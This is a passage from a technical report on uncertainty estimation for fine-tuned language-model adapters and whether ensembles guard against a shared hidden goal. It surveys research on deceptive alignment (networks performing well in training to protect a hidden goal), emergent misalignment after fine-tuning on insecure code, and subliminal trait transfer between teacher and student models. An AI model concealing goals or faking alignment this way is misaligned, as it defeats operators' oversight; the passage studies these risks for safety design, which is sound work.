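The simplest method keeps dropout on after training. Each run drops a random selection of the adapter's inputs, and the operator averages the outputs of several runs. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 that this is a form of variational inference, but later work found that it can approximate the posterior very poorly. One reason for doubt is that the designer usually picks the dropout rate by hand, so the rate doesn't change with the amount of training data.

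The *Laplace approximation* measures how sharply the energy U rises around the weights of a trained adapter. For a single weight, if U has second derivative h at the trained value, the approximation is a normal distribution centred there with variance 1/h. With h = 100, the standard deviation is 0.1. If moving the weight by one unit moves the network's output (before conversion to a probability) by 2, that output has a standard deviation of 0.2. With many weights, h becomes a large matrix, which programs store in compressed form. A version that requires less computation applies the approximation only to the last layer.

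The operator can instead train several adapters on the same base model from different random seeds and average their outputs, which requires no such approximation. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) interprets such an ensemble as an approximate posterior for the fine-tuned model.

Variational methods learn the spread during training. BLoB (2024) gives each entry of A its own mean and standard deviation and keeps B fixed, which adds 32,768 numbers to the adapter in the example. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScalaBL, which puts r random numbers between B and A instead. The example then needs only eight standard deviations, and a whole language model needs about 1,000 extra parameters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) generates both A and B from small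 random matrices. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly masks some of the r components of the product BA.

A method called TFB needs no additional training. It adds random noise to a finished adapter and searches for the largest amount that leaves the training loss almost unchanged. The sampled weight settings have about the same loss, but they all lie near one solution.

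Lin and colleagues measured running times on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The table gives each time as a multiple of the time for one ordinary adapter.

| Method | Random part | Fixed part | Running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout, 4 samples | Choice of adapter inputs | Base and adapter | 4 |
| Laplace, last layer | Last layer's adapter | Base and other adapters | 1.9 |
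| Laplace, all adapters | A and B | Base | 4.4 |
| Ensemble of 3 adapters | A and B | Base | 3 |
| BLoB, 4 samples | A | Base and B | 6.3 |
| Bayesian-LoRA, 4 samples | A and B | Base | 2.8 |

Training three adapters takes three times as long as training one, while BLoB adds about 11% and Bayesian-LoRA about 23%. Adapters save a great deal of memory and training, but most of these methods still run the whole network once per sample. In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) timed the methods with ten samples each and found no sampling method much faster than the others, so the differences in the table may partly reflect the software. They also found that Laplace needed far more memory at run time than any other method, and that its memory use grew fastest with the size of the base network.

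### Epistemic neural networks

Running the base only once per query is possible if the random part comes after it. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, add a small network called an *epinet* to a finished one. The combined output is

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z),

where μ is the base, φ(x) is a set of values from inside it, such as its last hidden layer, and z is a list of random numbers. The epinet σ has a trained part and a *prior network*, whose random weights never change. At first the prior network makes the output vary with z. Training then adjusts the other part until the output fits the data for every likely z, so the remaining variation should be greatest where the data say little.

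For photographs from ImageNet, z had 30 numbers and the trained part had one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The base stayed frozen, and the whole system had fewer parameters than two ensemble members. The team judged it by *joint predictions*, which assign one probability to a combination of answers. Suppose the chemical plant has two identical tanks. If theories A and B are equally likely, the probability that both tanks run away at 70 °C is 0.5 × 0.98² + 0.5 × 0.02², or about 0.48. A classifier that gives each tank a probability of 0.5 and treats the tanks as unrelated would give 0.25.

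On joint log loss, the epinet beat an ensemble of 100 networks by a wide margin, but its predictions for single photographs were hardly better than the base network's. This limits its value for an inference network, because an operator can ask such a network directly whether both tanks will run away. Variation with z could still warn of computational uncertainty. Osband and colleagues prove that an epinet approaches the exact Bayesian answer as the number of entries in z grows, but only for linear models with normally distributed noise.

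### Whether a few random weights are enough

The epinet has only 30 random inputs, and ScalaBL has eight per matrix in the example. Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, showed that such small numbers need not limit the distributions that a network can produce. Their theorem concerns a network that takes an input x and some random noise and outputs a sample of the answer y. It assumes that some continuous function g turns normally distributed noise η into correct samples:

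y = g(η, x).

If the posterior for the temperature at which the side reaction takes over has mean 65 °C and standard deviation 4 °C, then g = 65 + 4η, and one random number is enough. An answer with n dimensions usually needs n random numbers. By the theorem, a sufficiently wide network with a few random biases and every other weight fixed can match g to within any chosen error, for all x in a closed and bounded region and all noise up to any chosen size.

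The noise has to enter before the last layer, and each hidden layer needs enough ordinary neurons to pass the input x on intact. The theorem doesn't cover networks in which every weight is random, because random layers can destroy information about x. Networks in which only the last layer is random are generally too limited. Their output is a linear function of the random weights, so normally distributed weights can only give normally distributed answers.

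The theorem adds nothing for yes-or-no queries because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, a network with no random weights can output the probability of each class, and one random draw then produces the answer. An inference network already outputs such probabilities, so a single setting of its weights could in principle approximate the target posterior arbitrarily closely, if training found it.

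The ability to express a distribution also doesn't make the random weights a posterior. The noise in the theorem represents uncertainty about the world, and its distribution needn't depend on the training data at all. A small model shows what can go wrong when an operator fixes some weights and samples others. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the posterior gives each weight an independent standard deviation of 1. If the operator fixes w₁ at its mean and samples only w₂, the standard deviations of the output are:

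| Query (x₁, x₂) | Both weights random | Only w₂ random |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| (3, 3) | 4.2 | 3 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |

On the last query, all the samples give the same output only because the operator chose to fix w₁. Sharma and colleagues accept that partly random networks do not approximate the full average.

They doubt, however, that anyone has actually computed the full average. They re-examined the networks that Izmailov's team had sampled with 512 chips. The three runs all gave the same top answer on 90% of ordinary test photographs, but on less than 60% of photographs with certain corruptions. Artificial runs made by resampling a single run agreed on more than 94% of photographs in every case, so the disagreement came from the real runs exploring different parts of the posterior.

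In practice, making every weight random also gave no consistent benefit across four approximation methods and eight data sets. On CIFAR-100, for example, variational inference over all the weights gave a worse log loss (0.944) than an ordinary network (0.862) or a network in which only the last part was random (0.834). These comparisons support the practical use of partial methods, but they measure predictions, not closeness to a weight posterior.

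### Calibration of adapted language models

Samplawski and colleagues tested adapter methods on Qwen3, a family of open language models. One task was Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two names or nouns fills a gap in a sentence. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model after training on 160 or 10,234 questions, averaged over four seeds. *Expected calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so 0.25 means an average gap of 25 percentage points.

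| Method | Log loss, 160 | Log loss, 10,234 | Calibration error, 160 | Calibration error, 10,234 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adapter | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.264 | 0.053 |
| One adapter, rescaled | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.132 | 0.058 |
| Dropout | 2.99 | 0.36 | 0.261 | 0.053 |
| Ensemble of 10 adapters | 2.54 | 0.36 | 0.252 | 0.052 |
| TFB | 2.06 | 0.36 | 0.231 | 0.041 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.152 | 0.023 |
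| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.126 | 0.035 |
| Laplace | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.177 | 0.023 |

Giving each choice a probability of 0.5 would result in a log loss of 0.69. With 160 questions, a single adapter was right 72% of the time but so overconfident that its log loss was more than four times that. Dropout and the ensemble barely helped, presumably because the samples shared most of their confident mistakes. The ensemble did much better in other conditions. With the 14-billion-parameter version and 2,558 training questions, its log loss of 0.36 was the lowest of any method, compared with 1.10 for a single adapter.

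The second row shows *temperature scaling*, which isn't a Bayesian method. It divides the output by a single number T, fitted on separate questions, before converting it to a probability. With T = 3, a probability of 0.99 becomes 0.82. With few training questions, this did about as well as the best Bayesian methods, but it used 30,164 labelled validation questions when the adapter had only 160 for training. A scientist with little data could not do that. Simulation could supply the extra questions for an inference network, but rescaling, like correcting credibility levels after training, can't single out the badly wrong answers.

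With 10,234 questions, the methods' results mostly converged. Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when the base model has learned little about a subject and training data are scarce. Disagreement between samples was also useful for choosing new training examples. In a task that required matching graphs to formulas, the team repeatedly used each method to select ten more examples. Most Bayesian methods, which added examples on which their samples disagreed, reached a lower log loss than single adapters, which added those with the least certain outputs. Designers of an inference network could choose simulated queries in the same way.

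A model can have a low calibration error and still predict poorly. Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA cut the calibration error of Llama-2-7B on a small Winogrande training set from 0.308 to 0.049, the lowest of nine methods. But its log loss was 0.79, worse than the 0.69 that a coin flip would score, while BLoB reached 0.63 with nearly twice the calibration error. On mathematics problems, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Bayesian-LoRA did better than its competitors on both measures, lowering log loss from 2.17 to 0.51 and calibration error from 0.122 to 0.058.

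### Results on unfamiliar questions

Lin and colleagues also trained adapters on elementary science questions and tested them on law questions with four choices. The table gives results for six of the nine methods.

| Method | Calibration error, science | Calibration error, law | Accuracy, law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adapter | 0.098 | 0.352 | 37.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.227 | 37.4% |
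| Laplace, last layer | 0.054 | 0.336 | 37.1% |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.035 | 0.239 | 37.3% |
| BLoB | 0.038 | 0.253 | 37.4% |
| Bayesian-LoRA | 0.057 | 0.165 | 37.9% |

Every method was much less well calibrated on law than on science, and calibration on science poorly predicted which methods would be best calibrated on law. Averaging made the model less confident in its wrong answers about law but hardly changed its accuracy, which ranged from 36.1% to 37.9% across all nine methods.

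Samplawski and colleagues saw something similar when they added noise to medical scans. Accuracy fell sharply for every method, but most of the Bayesian ones were less confident in their errors than a single adapter. Temperature scaling again did about as well. In a logic task, models trained on circuit diagrams could also handle the same problems written as formulas, but models trained on formulas could not handle the diagrams. This was true of every method, so averaging did not provide a skill that none of the samples had learned.

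### Errors in the frozen base

Every sample uses the same pretrained weights W₀. Like fine-tuned copies of one base model, the samples therefore share any error in W₀ that the adapter does not remove. Whether the adapter can remove an error depends on what it can change and on the fine-tuning data.

In a rank-8 adapter, A reduces an input of 4,096 numbers to eight. BA contributes nothing for inputs in the remaining 4,088 directions, so the matrix treats them exactly as it did in the base model. Under ScalaBL, A and B are the same in every sample, so the adapter always ignores the same directions. Under BLoB, A varies but B doesn't, so the samples can change the matrix's output in only eight directions. The adapters in a large model's many layers can together change its behaviour considerably, so low rank alone doesn't make an error permanent.

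Methods that act only at the end of the network face a stricter limit. The inference network that ignores laboratory tests, for example, should lower its output from 0.5 to 0.04 after a test without a runaway. If the base's last hidden layer has the same values before and after the test, any new last layer must give the same output in both cases. The same holds for an epinet whose trained part depends on the input only through that layer. The output with the smallest worst-case error is 0.27, which is off by 0.23 in both cases. Drawing more samples cannot reduce that error, because the base has discarded the test result.

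Even an adapter that could correct the error needs relevant data to do so. Suppose the base outputs 0.02 for a query whose target is 0.5, and the fine-tuning data contain nothing relevant. The adapter's posterior then stays close to its prior for that query, and the samples scatter around the base's answer. If they have a standard deviation of 1 before conversion to probabilities, their average probability is about 0.03, still under the plant's 5% limit. A single simulated case of the right type would reduce this error more than any number of samples.

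These methods therefore measure uncertainty about the fine-tuning, given the base model. They can't measure how much the answers would change if pretraining had gone differently, and a hidden goal the base model acquired in pretraining could be present in every sample.

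## Whether networks trained the same way share the same hidden goal

An ensemble protects against a hidden goal only if some of its members lack it. If all the members share the goal, their average serves it too, and they agree on exactly the queries where the operator most needs a warning.

A network in an ensemble can acquire a hidden goal by chance, because of its starting weights or the order of its training examples. A different seed would probably not have produced that goal, so adding networks dilutes its influence on the ensemble. But the goal can also come from something all the networks share, such as the training data, the objective or a pretrained base. In that case, training more networks the same way only produces more networks with the goal.

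### A model with a common cause

Call everything about training except the seed the *recipe*. Suppose that with probability c the recipe gives every member the goal, and that otherwise each member acquires it independently with probability p. All K members then have the goal with probability

c + (1 − c)p^K.

With c = 0.05 and p = 0.2, a single member has the goal with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24. The last column of the table shows the result if members had the same individual risk but were independent.

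| Members | All have the goal (common cause possible) | All have the goal (independent members) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.058 |
| 3 | 0.058 | 0.014 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.0000006 |

Three members remove most of the accidental risk. Adding more achieves almost nothing, because the probability that all members have the goal cannot fall below c. An operator who knew that each member had a 0.24 chance of having the goal, and assumed the members were independent, would underestimate the chance that all five have it by a factor of about 63.

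A training recipe may produce the hidden goal with some random seeds and not others. Let θ be the share of seeds with which it does. The operator doesn't know θ, so the probability that all K members of an ensemble have the goal is E[θ^K], the average of θ^K over the possible values of θ. This is never less than (E[θ])^K, which would be the probability if the members were independent. The gap is largest when θ is close to 0 for some recipes and close to 1 for others, and it disappears when every recipe has the same θ. How much an ensemble helps therefore depends on whether goals vary more between seeds or between recipes.

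With a reliable test for the goal, a few training runs would help settle this. In the example, finding the goal in one member raises the probability of a common cause from 0.05 to 0.05/0.24, or 0.21. The probability rises to 0.57 if the first two members have the goal, and to 0.87 if the first three do. One member without the goal would rule out the common cause.

Networks trained the same way could also have different hidden goals. Two such networks would then give the same false answer only on queries where that answer serves both goals, so the model overestimates the danger unless "the goal" means one particular goal.

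### Arguments for convergence and for path dependence

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, discussed the role of the seed in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He considered networks that perform well in training because good performance keeps further training from changing a hidden goal. Such a network gives the same outputs during training as an honest one, so which of the two emerges depends on the *inductive biases* of training, the tendencies that lead it to one of several equally good solutions.

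Hubinger describes two extremes of *path dependence*. When it is low, similar training runs end in essentially the same solution, whatever happened early on. When it is high, small early differences can lead to networks that behave very differently.

In one of Hubinger's examples, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, and is then given the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both fit the training data perfectly, but according to Hubinger the trained network always sorts by colour. All the networks in an ensemble trained this way would therefore sort by colour, even if the designers had meant them to sort by shape.

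He also cites experiments by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often ordinary training finds a particular solution with how often random weights that fit the data produce it. The two frequencies were similar, which suggests that the details of the training path matter little. Greenblatt relied on a similar idea in his debate with Skalse.

If training has low path dependence and favours simple solutions, networks trained the same way could plausibly share a hidden goal. A network with a simple hidden goal and an understanding of what its trainers reward may be simpler than one with the intended behaviour built in. In that case, almost every seed would produce a hidden goal, θ would be close to 1, and an ensemble wouldn't help. If the intended behaviour is simpler, θ would be close to 0 and an ensemble wouldn't be needed.

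Fehlauer and colleagues give another reason to expect convergence, which is that language models that fit the distribution of their training text perfectly would all make the same predictions. Their larger models grew more alike late in training, but for infrequent words the runs ended further apart than they started. This is partly because untrained models give every word about the same probability and so agree trivially. Still, the results for rare words are more relevant here, because a hidden goal would affect rare queries.

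As evidence for high path dependence, Hubinger cited the copies of BERT that generalized so differently, and reinforcement learning, where the same set-up can succeed on one run and learn almost nothing on the next. He considered both high and low path dependence possible but leaned slightly towards low. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* similarly divides the arguments about hidden goals into those about the path training takes and those about the properties of the final network.

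A companion post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, raises the question of whether properties such as "deceptiveness" and "goal" vary across training runs, but does not answer it. It also distinguishes variation along a spectrum from variation between a few distinct clusters. The common-cause model assumes clusters, since each member either has the goal or lacks it. A commenter replied that path dependence probably differs between training processes, so designers could treat it as a design choice.

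Agreement between seeds also doesn't show that the result is inevitable. Almost every seed could lead to the same goal, while a small deliberate change to training, such as a different penalty on the weights early on, could lead to a different one. If so, varying the training procedure improves an ensemble more than varying the seed.

### Emergent misalignment across seeds and models

No experiment has measured how often hidden goals recur across seeds in inference networks. The nearest evidence concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a language model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and other models on computer code with security flaws. GPT-4o then expressed willingness to harm people, although none of the training examples did. The effect largely disappeared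 when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team judged 20% of answers misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Even a model with emergent misalignment therefore gives acceptable answers most of the time.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested whether the effect recurs across seeds. They fine-tuned twelve open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, using two seeds for each. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a separate language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure version scored than the secure one. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

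| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. In total, the effect was significant in seven of the 24 combinations of model and seed, or 29%. If each combination independently had a 29% chance of showing the effect, both seeds would show it in about 8.5% of models, or about one of the twelve. Two models showed it with both seeds. Twelve models are too few to rule out chance, but this pattern is what we would expect if θ varies between recipes.

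The three inconsistent models also scored lower with both seeds, so the seeds may have changed the strength of the effect more than its presence. Timing also varied between seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without a significant effect was step 24 of about 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Susceptibility rose with model size (correlation 0.67), and the two consistent models both have more than 200 billion parameters. If that trend holds, varying the seed will provide less protection in the largest networks.

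Other changes to the training run made little difference in one experiment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, to look for a solution that fitted the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful improvement in behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same region of weights.

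Nadaf's experiments suggest that the common cause is in the base model. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process identical responses under two instructions, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the resulting differences in the model's internal activity pointed in much the same few directions for four unrelated subjects. Models that other researchers had separately fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice also shared an internal direction, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 by chance.

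To test whether these directions matter, Nadaf blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions changed nothing. But the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. The results come from one model.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that all misaligned models share one direction. In their Olmo models, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Their paper and Nadaf's disagree less than they seem to, because Nadaf compared models trained on three kinds of advice, and Li's team also found high similarity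 between models trained on advice.

Li and colleagues could also predict which questions a model would answer harmfully before fine-tuning it. They measured how far each test question lay from the training questions in the original model's internal activity. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to questions closer to the training questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across twelve combinations of model and data. This is a problem for an ensemble that shares a base model and training data, because its members would tend to misbehave on the same questions.

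The measured rates are sensitive to experimental details. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models using one training seed per combination of model and data, and warns that its error bars understate the total uncertainty. Some apparent differences between models may therefore be due to the choice of seed.

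### Subliminal learning between networks

Networks can also come to share a trait because one of them generated the other's training data. Cloud and colleagues named this *subliminal learning* in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the standard experiment:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
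2. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining responses, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than it did before. Cloud's team explained this for students that start from the same weights as the teacher, and a simplified calculation shows the idea. Let the student have weights w and the teacher weights w + δ, where the small change δ includes the trait. Let G be the matrix of derivatives of the student's outputs on the training inputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Gδ. One training step that reduces half the squared difference, with learning rate η, changes the student's weights by

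Δw ≈ ηGᵀGδ,

and the component of this change along δ has the sign of

δᵀΔw ≈ η|Gδ|² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, whatever the training inputs are about. If the two networks start from different weights, δ is no longer the difference between them, so the argument fails.

Several experiments found no transfer between different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for cats named cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model trained to count letters passed some of that skill to a student with the same base through answers to unrelated instructions. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% its control scored.

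In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found weak transfer even without shared starting weights. They used small Pythia language models whose pretraining differed in known ways. For each condition, the table gives the share of students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

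| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Separate pretraining therefore greatly reduced transfer but did not eliminate it. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, transfer occurred in all four conditions, and pairs with the same pretrained model did not consistently show more of it. An inference network that learns from another network's probabilities may have less protection than the table suggests.

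The effect may be less general than it appears from these numbers. Nief and colleagues found it only with low-rank adapters of suitable rank, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. Tang and colleagues disagree that adapters are necessary, because they observed transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

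Nief's team also found that the seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the seed used to train the student. Five students trained on one data set could acquire the same trait, whatever their seeds. This matters for the Scientist AI because its inference network can learn from examples that the world model generates. If a trait can spread through such examples, training every member of an ensemble on the same set would expose them all to the same source of that trait. Using separate starting weights and separately generated examples should reduce this shared influence, but it would require more computation.

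### What the results imply for a predictor

Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning show that networks can share a disposition that nobody explicitly put into the training data. But researchers started these experiments with a bad data set or a biased teacher, so the results are better evidence of how a disposition spreads than of how likely one is to arise in ordinary training.

The behaviour also differs from a hidden goal. A fine-tuned chat model that praises dictators may be imitating the kind of person who would give bad advice, without choosing its answers for their effects. A Scientist AI should have less reason to imitate that person, because its training data separate facts from records of what somebody wrote. Leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't remove the risk entirely. Two of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's table are base models, which haven't had the later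 training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and each showed a significant effect with one seed.

Reinforcement learning is a likely source of path dependence, because an agent's early behaviour affects the data it learns from later. A predictor that learns from a fixed stream of examples has no such feedback, so its training may produce fewer accidental goals and less variety between seeds. Suppose c and p are both 0.01. One network then has the goal with probability 0.0199, and all five members of an ensemble have it with probability 0.0100. The predictor is much safer than in the earlier example, but almost all of the benefit comes from its training, and the ensemble only halves the remaining risk.

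### Training members to disagree

If seeds provide too little variety, designers can train members to disagree on *unlabelled* inputs, for which they have no correct answers. Two methods from 2022 do this. DivDis, by Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, trains several output layers on top of one shared network. It makes their predictions on unlabelled inputs as statistically independent as possible, then uses a few labelled examples to choose among them. D-BAT, by Matteo Pagliardini and colleagues, trains networks one after another. Besides the usual loss on labelled examples, the second network has a penalty on each unlabelled input,

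−log(q₁(1 − q₂) + (1 − q₁)q₂),

where q₁ and q₂ are the two networks' probabilities of yes. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that answers drawn from the two networks differ.

Both methods suit the example of coloured shapes. The first network sorts by colour, and the unlabelled images include shapes with swapped colours. The second network can sort by shape, which still fits the training data but disagrees with the first network on those images. A few labelled images with swapped colours then show which rule the designers meant.

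D-BAT is difficult to apply to inference networks because every query has one correct probability. If the first network outputs 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 nats whatever the second outputs, so D-BAT doesn't push the second network in either direction. If the first outputs 0.02, the penalty is 3.24 nats when the second also outputs 0.02 but only 0.02 nats when it outputs 1. Suppose the first network has a hidden goal and outputs 0.02 for the chemical plant, where the target is 0.5. D-BAT pushes the second network towards 1, and the operator sees a large disagreement. But D-BAT also pushes the second network towards 1 if the first has no hidden goal and the target really is 0.02, so the operator can't tell from the two outputs which network is wrong.

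Simulation can settle such a case, so these methods would be more useful for finding suspicious queries than for building the ensemble. A designer could train a second network to disagree with the first, simulate the queries on which the two disagree, and add the results to the training data. The operator would never need to use the second network's answers.

The unlabelled inputs would still need to include queries that the hidden goal affects, and a random set would probably miss them if they are rare. A goal that affects answers only after deployment might not be detectable with any such set. Two networks could also avoid the penalty by disagreeing about something irrelevant while sharing the goal. DivDis has the further problem that its output layers share the network beneath them, much as the members of an adapter ensemble share a frozen base.

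Varying the training recipe addresses the common cause more directly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some cause gives the hidden goal to networks from every recipe, and that otherwise each recipe independently has a 4% chance of giving it to all of its own networks. With many members from one recipe, the probability that all of them have the goal is about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.050. With many members from each of two recipes, it falls to about 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04² = 0.012. Recipes could differ in their bases, objectives and sets of simulated examples to help achieve this. However, the prior and the real data have to stay the same, because they define the posterior that every member is supposed to approximate.

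## PAC-Bayes bounds: guarantees for distributions over networks

The probabilities in that example are guesses, because nobody has measured how often a training recipe produces a hidden goal. Learning theory offers guarantees that don't depend on such guesses. A *PAC-Bayes bound* is an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on the average true loss of networks drawn from a distribution over weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct.") The usual form limits only this average, not the loss of a single trained network, but there are several ways to get a similar guarantee for one network. PAC-Bayes bounds are therefore a weaker argument for averaging over weights than they first seem. All these guarantees are weak against rare failures.

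### The bound

David McAllester proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds in the late 1990s. The version below includes an improvement that Maurer (2013), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved for any loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √[ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) ].

- n is the number of training examples, at least 8, which must be independent draws from one source.
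- P is the prior, a distribution over weights that somebody fixes before seeing the examples.
- Q is any distribution over weights, and it may depend on the examples.
- L̂(Q) is the average training loss of networks drawn from Q.
- L(Q) is their average true loss, meaning the expected loss on a new example from the same source.
- KL(Q ‖ P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, in nats.
- δ is the chance that the examples are so unrepresentative that the bound fails.

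The bound holds for every Q at once, so an engineer can choose Q after looking at the training results. The prior doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior makes the divergence large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds. By contrast, a bad prior over weights made the Bayesian average's predictions wrong on corrupted photographs.

To get a sense of the divergence, suppose Q is the prior restricted to a region that has prior probability s. Then KL(Q ‖ P) = ln(1/s). A divergence of 5,000 nats therefore allows training to narrow the prior down to about one part in 10²¹⁷¹. With n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, the other term is ln(2 × 1,000/0.05) = ln 40,000 ≈ 10.6, and the gap between true and training loss is at most

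√(5,010.6 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.05.

If the networks' average training loss is 0.10, their average true loss is at most 0.15, unless the examples were among the unlucky 5%.

### Proof by change of measure

Q depends on the examples, so a search through many networks may pick ones that fit them by luck. The proof therefore starts with the prior, which does not depend on the examples, and then extends the result to Q, which makes the bound looser.

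1. Fix one network w in advance. Its training loss L̂(w) is an average of n independent numbers, so it is probably close to the true loss L(w). Let D(w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with probabilities L̂(w) and L(w). Maurer shows that the expected value of exp(nD(w)) over possible training sets is at most 2√n.
2. Average exp(nD(w)) over networks drawn from P. The expected value is still at most 2√n, because P does not depend on the examples. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ this average is no more than 2√n/δ.
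3. Move from P to Q. For any function g of the weights, E_Q[g] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln E_P[exp(g)]. Setting g = nD gives E_Q[nD] ≤ KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√n/δ).
4. Because this divergence is convex, its value for the two average losses, L̂(Q) and L(Q), is at most E_Q[D]. It is also at least 2(L(Q) − L̂(Q))². Dividing by 2n and taking the square root gives the bound.

The third step is the *change of measure*. Networks that fit the data well by chance are rare under the prior, so a Q that concentrates on them must diverge greatly from it. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) proves the inequality by showing that its right side minus its left side is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, from Q to the distribution proportional to P exp(g), and so is never negative.

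The last step loosens the bound when the training loss is small. Without it, the divergence between the two average losses in the example is at most 5,010.6/1,000,000 ≈ 0.005. If the training loss is zero, this limits the true loss to about 0.005, a tenth of the limit the square root gives.

### Why a point estimate has an infinite penalty

Give each weight a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let Q give it a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. Each weight then contributes

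m²/2 + (s² − 1)/2 + ln(1/s)

to the divergence. The last term grows without limit as s shrinks to zero. The table shows the effect for a network with a million weights and a million training examples. It leaves out the term m²/2, as if training had moved none of the means.

| Standard deviation s | Divergence (nats) | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 10,000 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 318,000 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 million | 0.95 |
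| 0.01 | 4.1 million | 1.43 |
| 0 (one weight setting) | infinite | infinite |

Since the loss is at most 1, a bound above 1 on the gap gives no information, and theorists call it *vacuous*. Any continuous prior assigns probability zero to a single weight setting, so a posterior concentrated on one setting has infinite divergence from the prior, and the bound is vacuous however well the network performs.

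The same is true of an ordinary ensemble, because five trained networks are just five points in the space of weights, which together also have prior probability zero. The bound therefore favours Bayesian neural networks that spread probability around each weight, and it gives a deep ensemble no advantage over one of its members.

### Guarantees for one predictor

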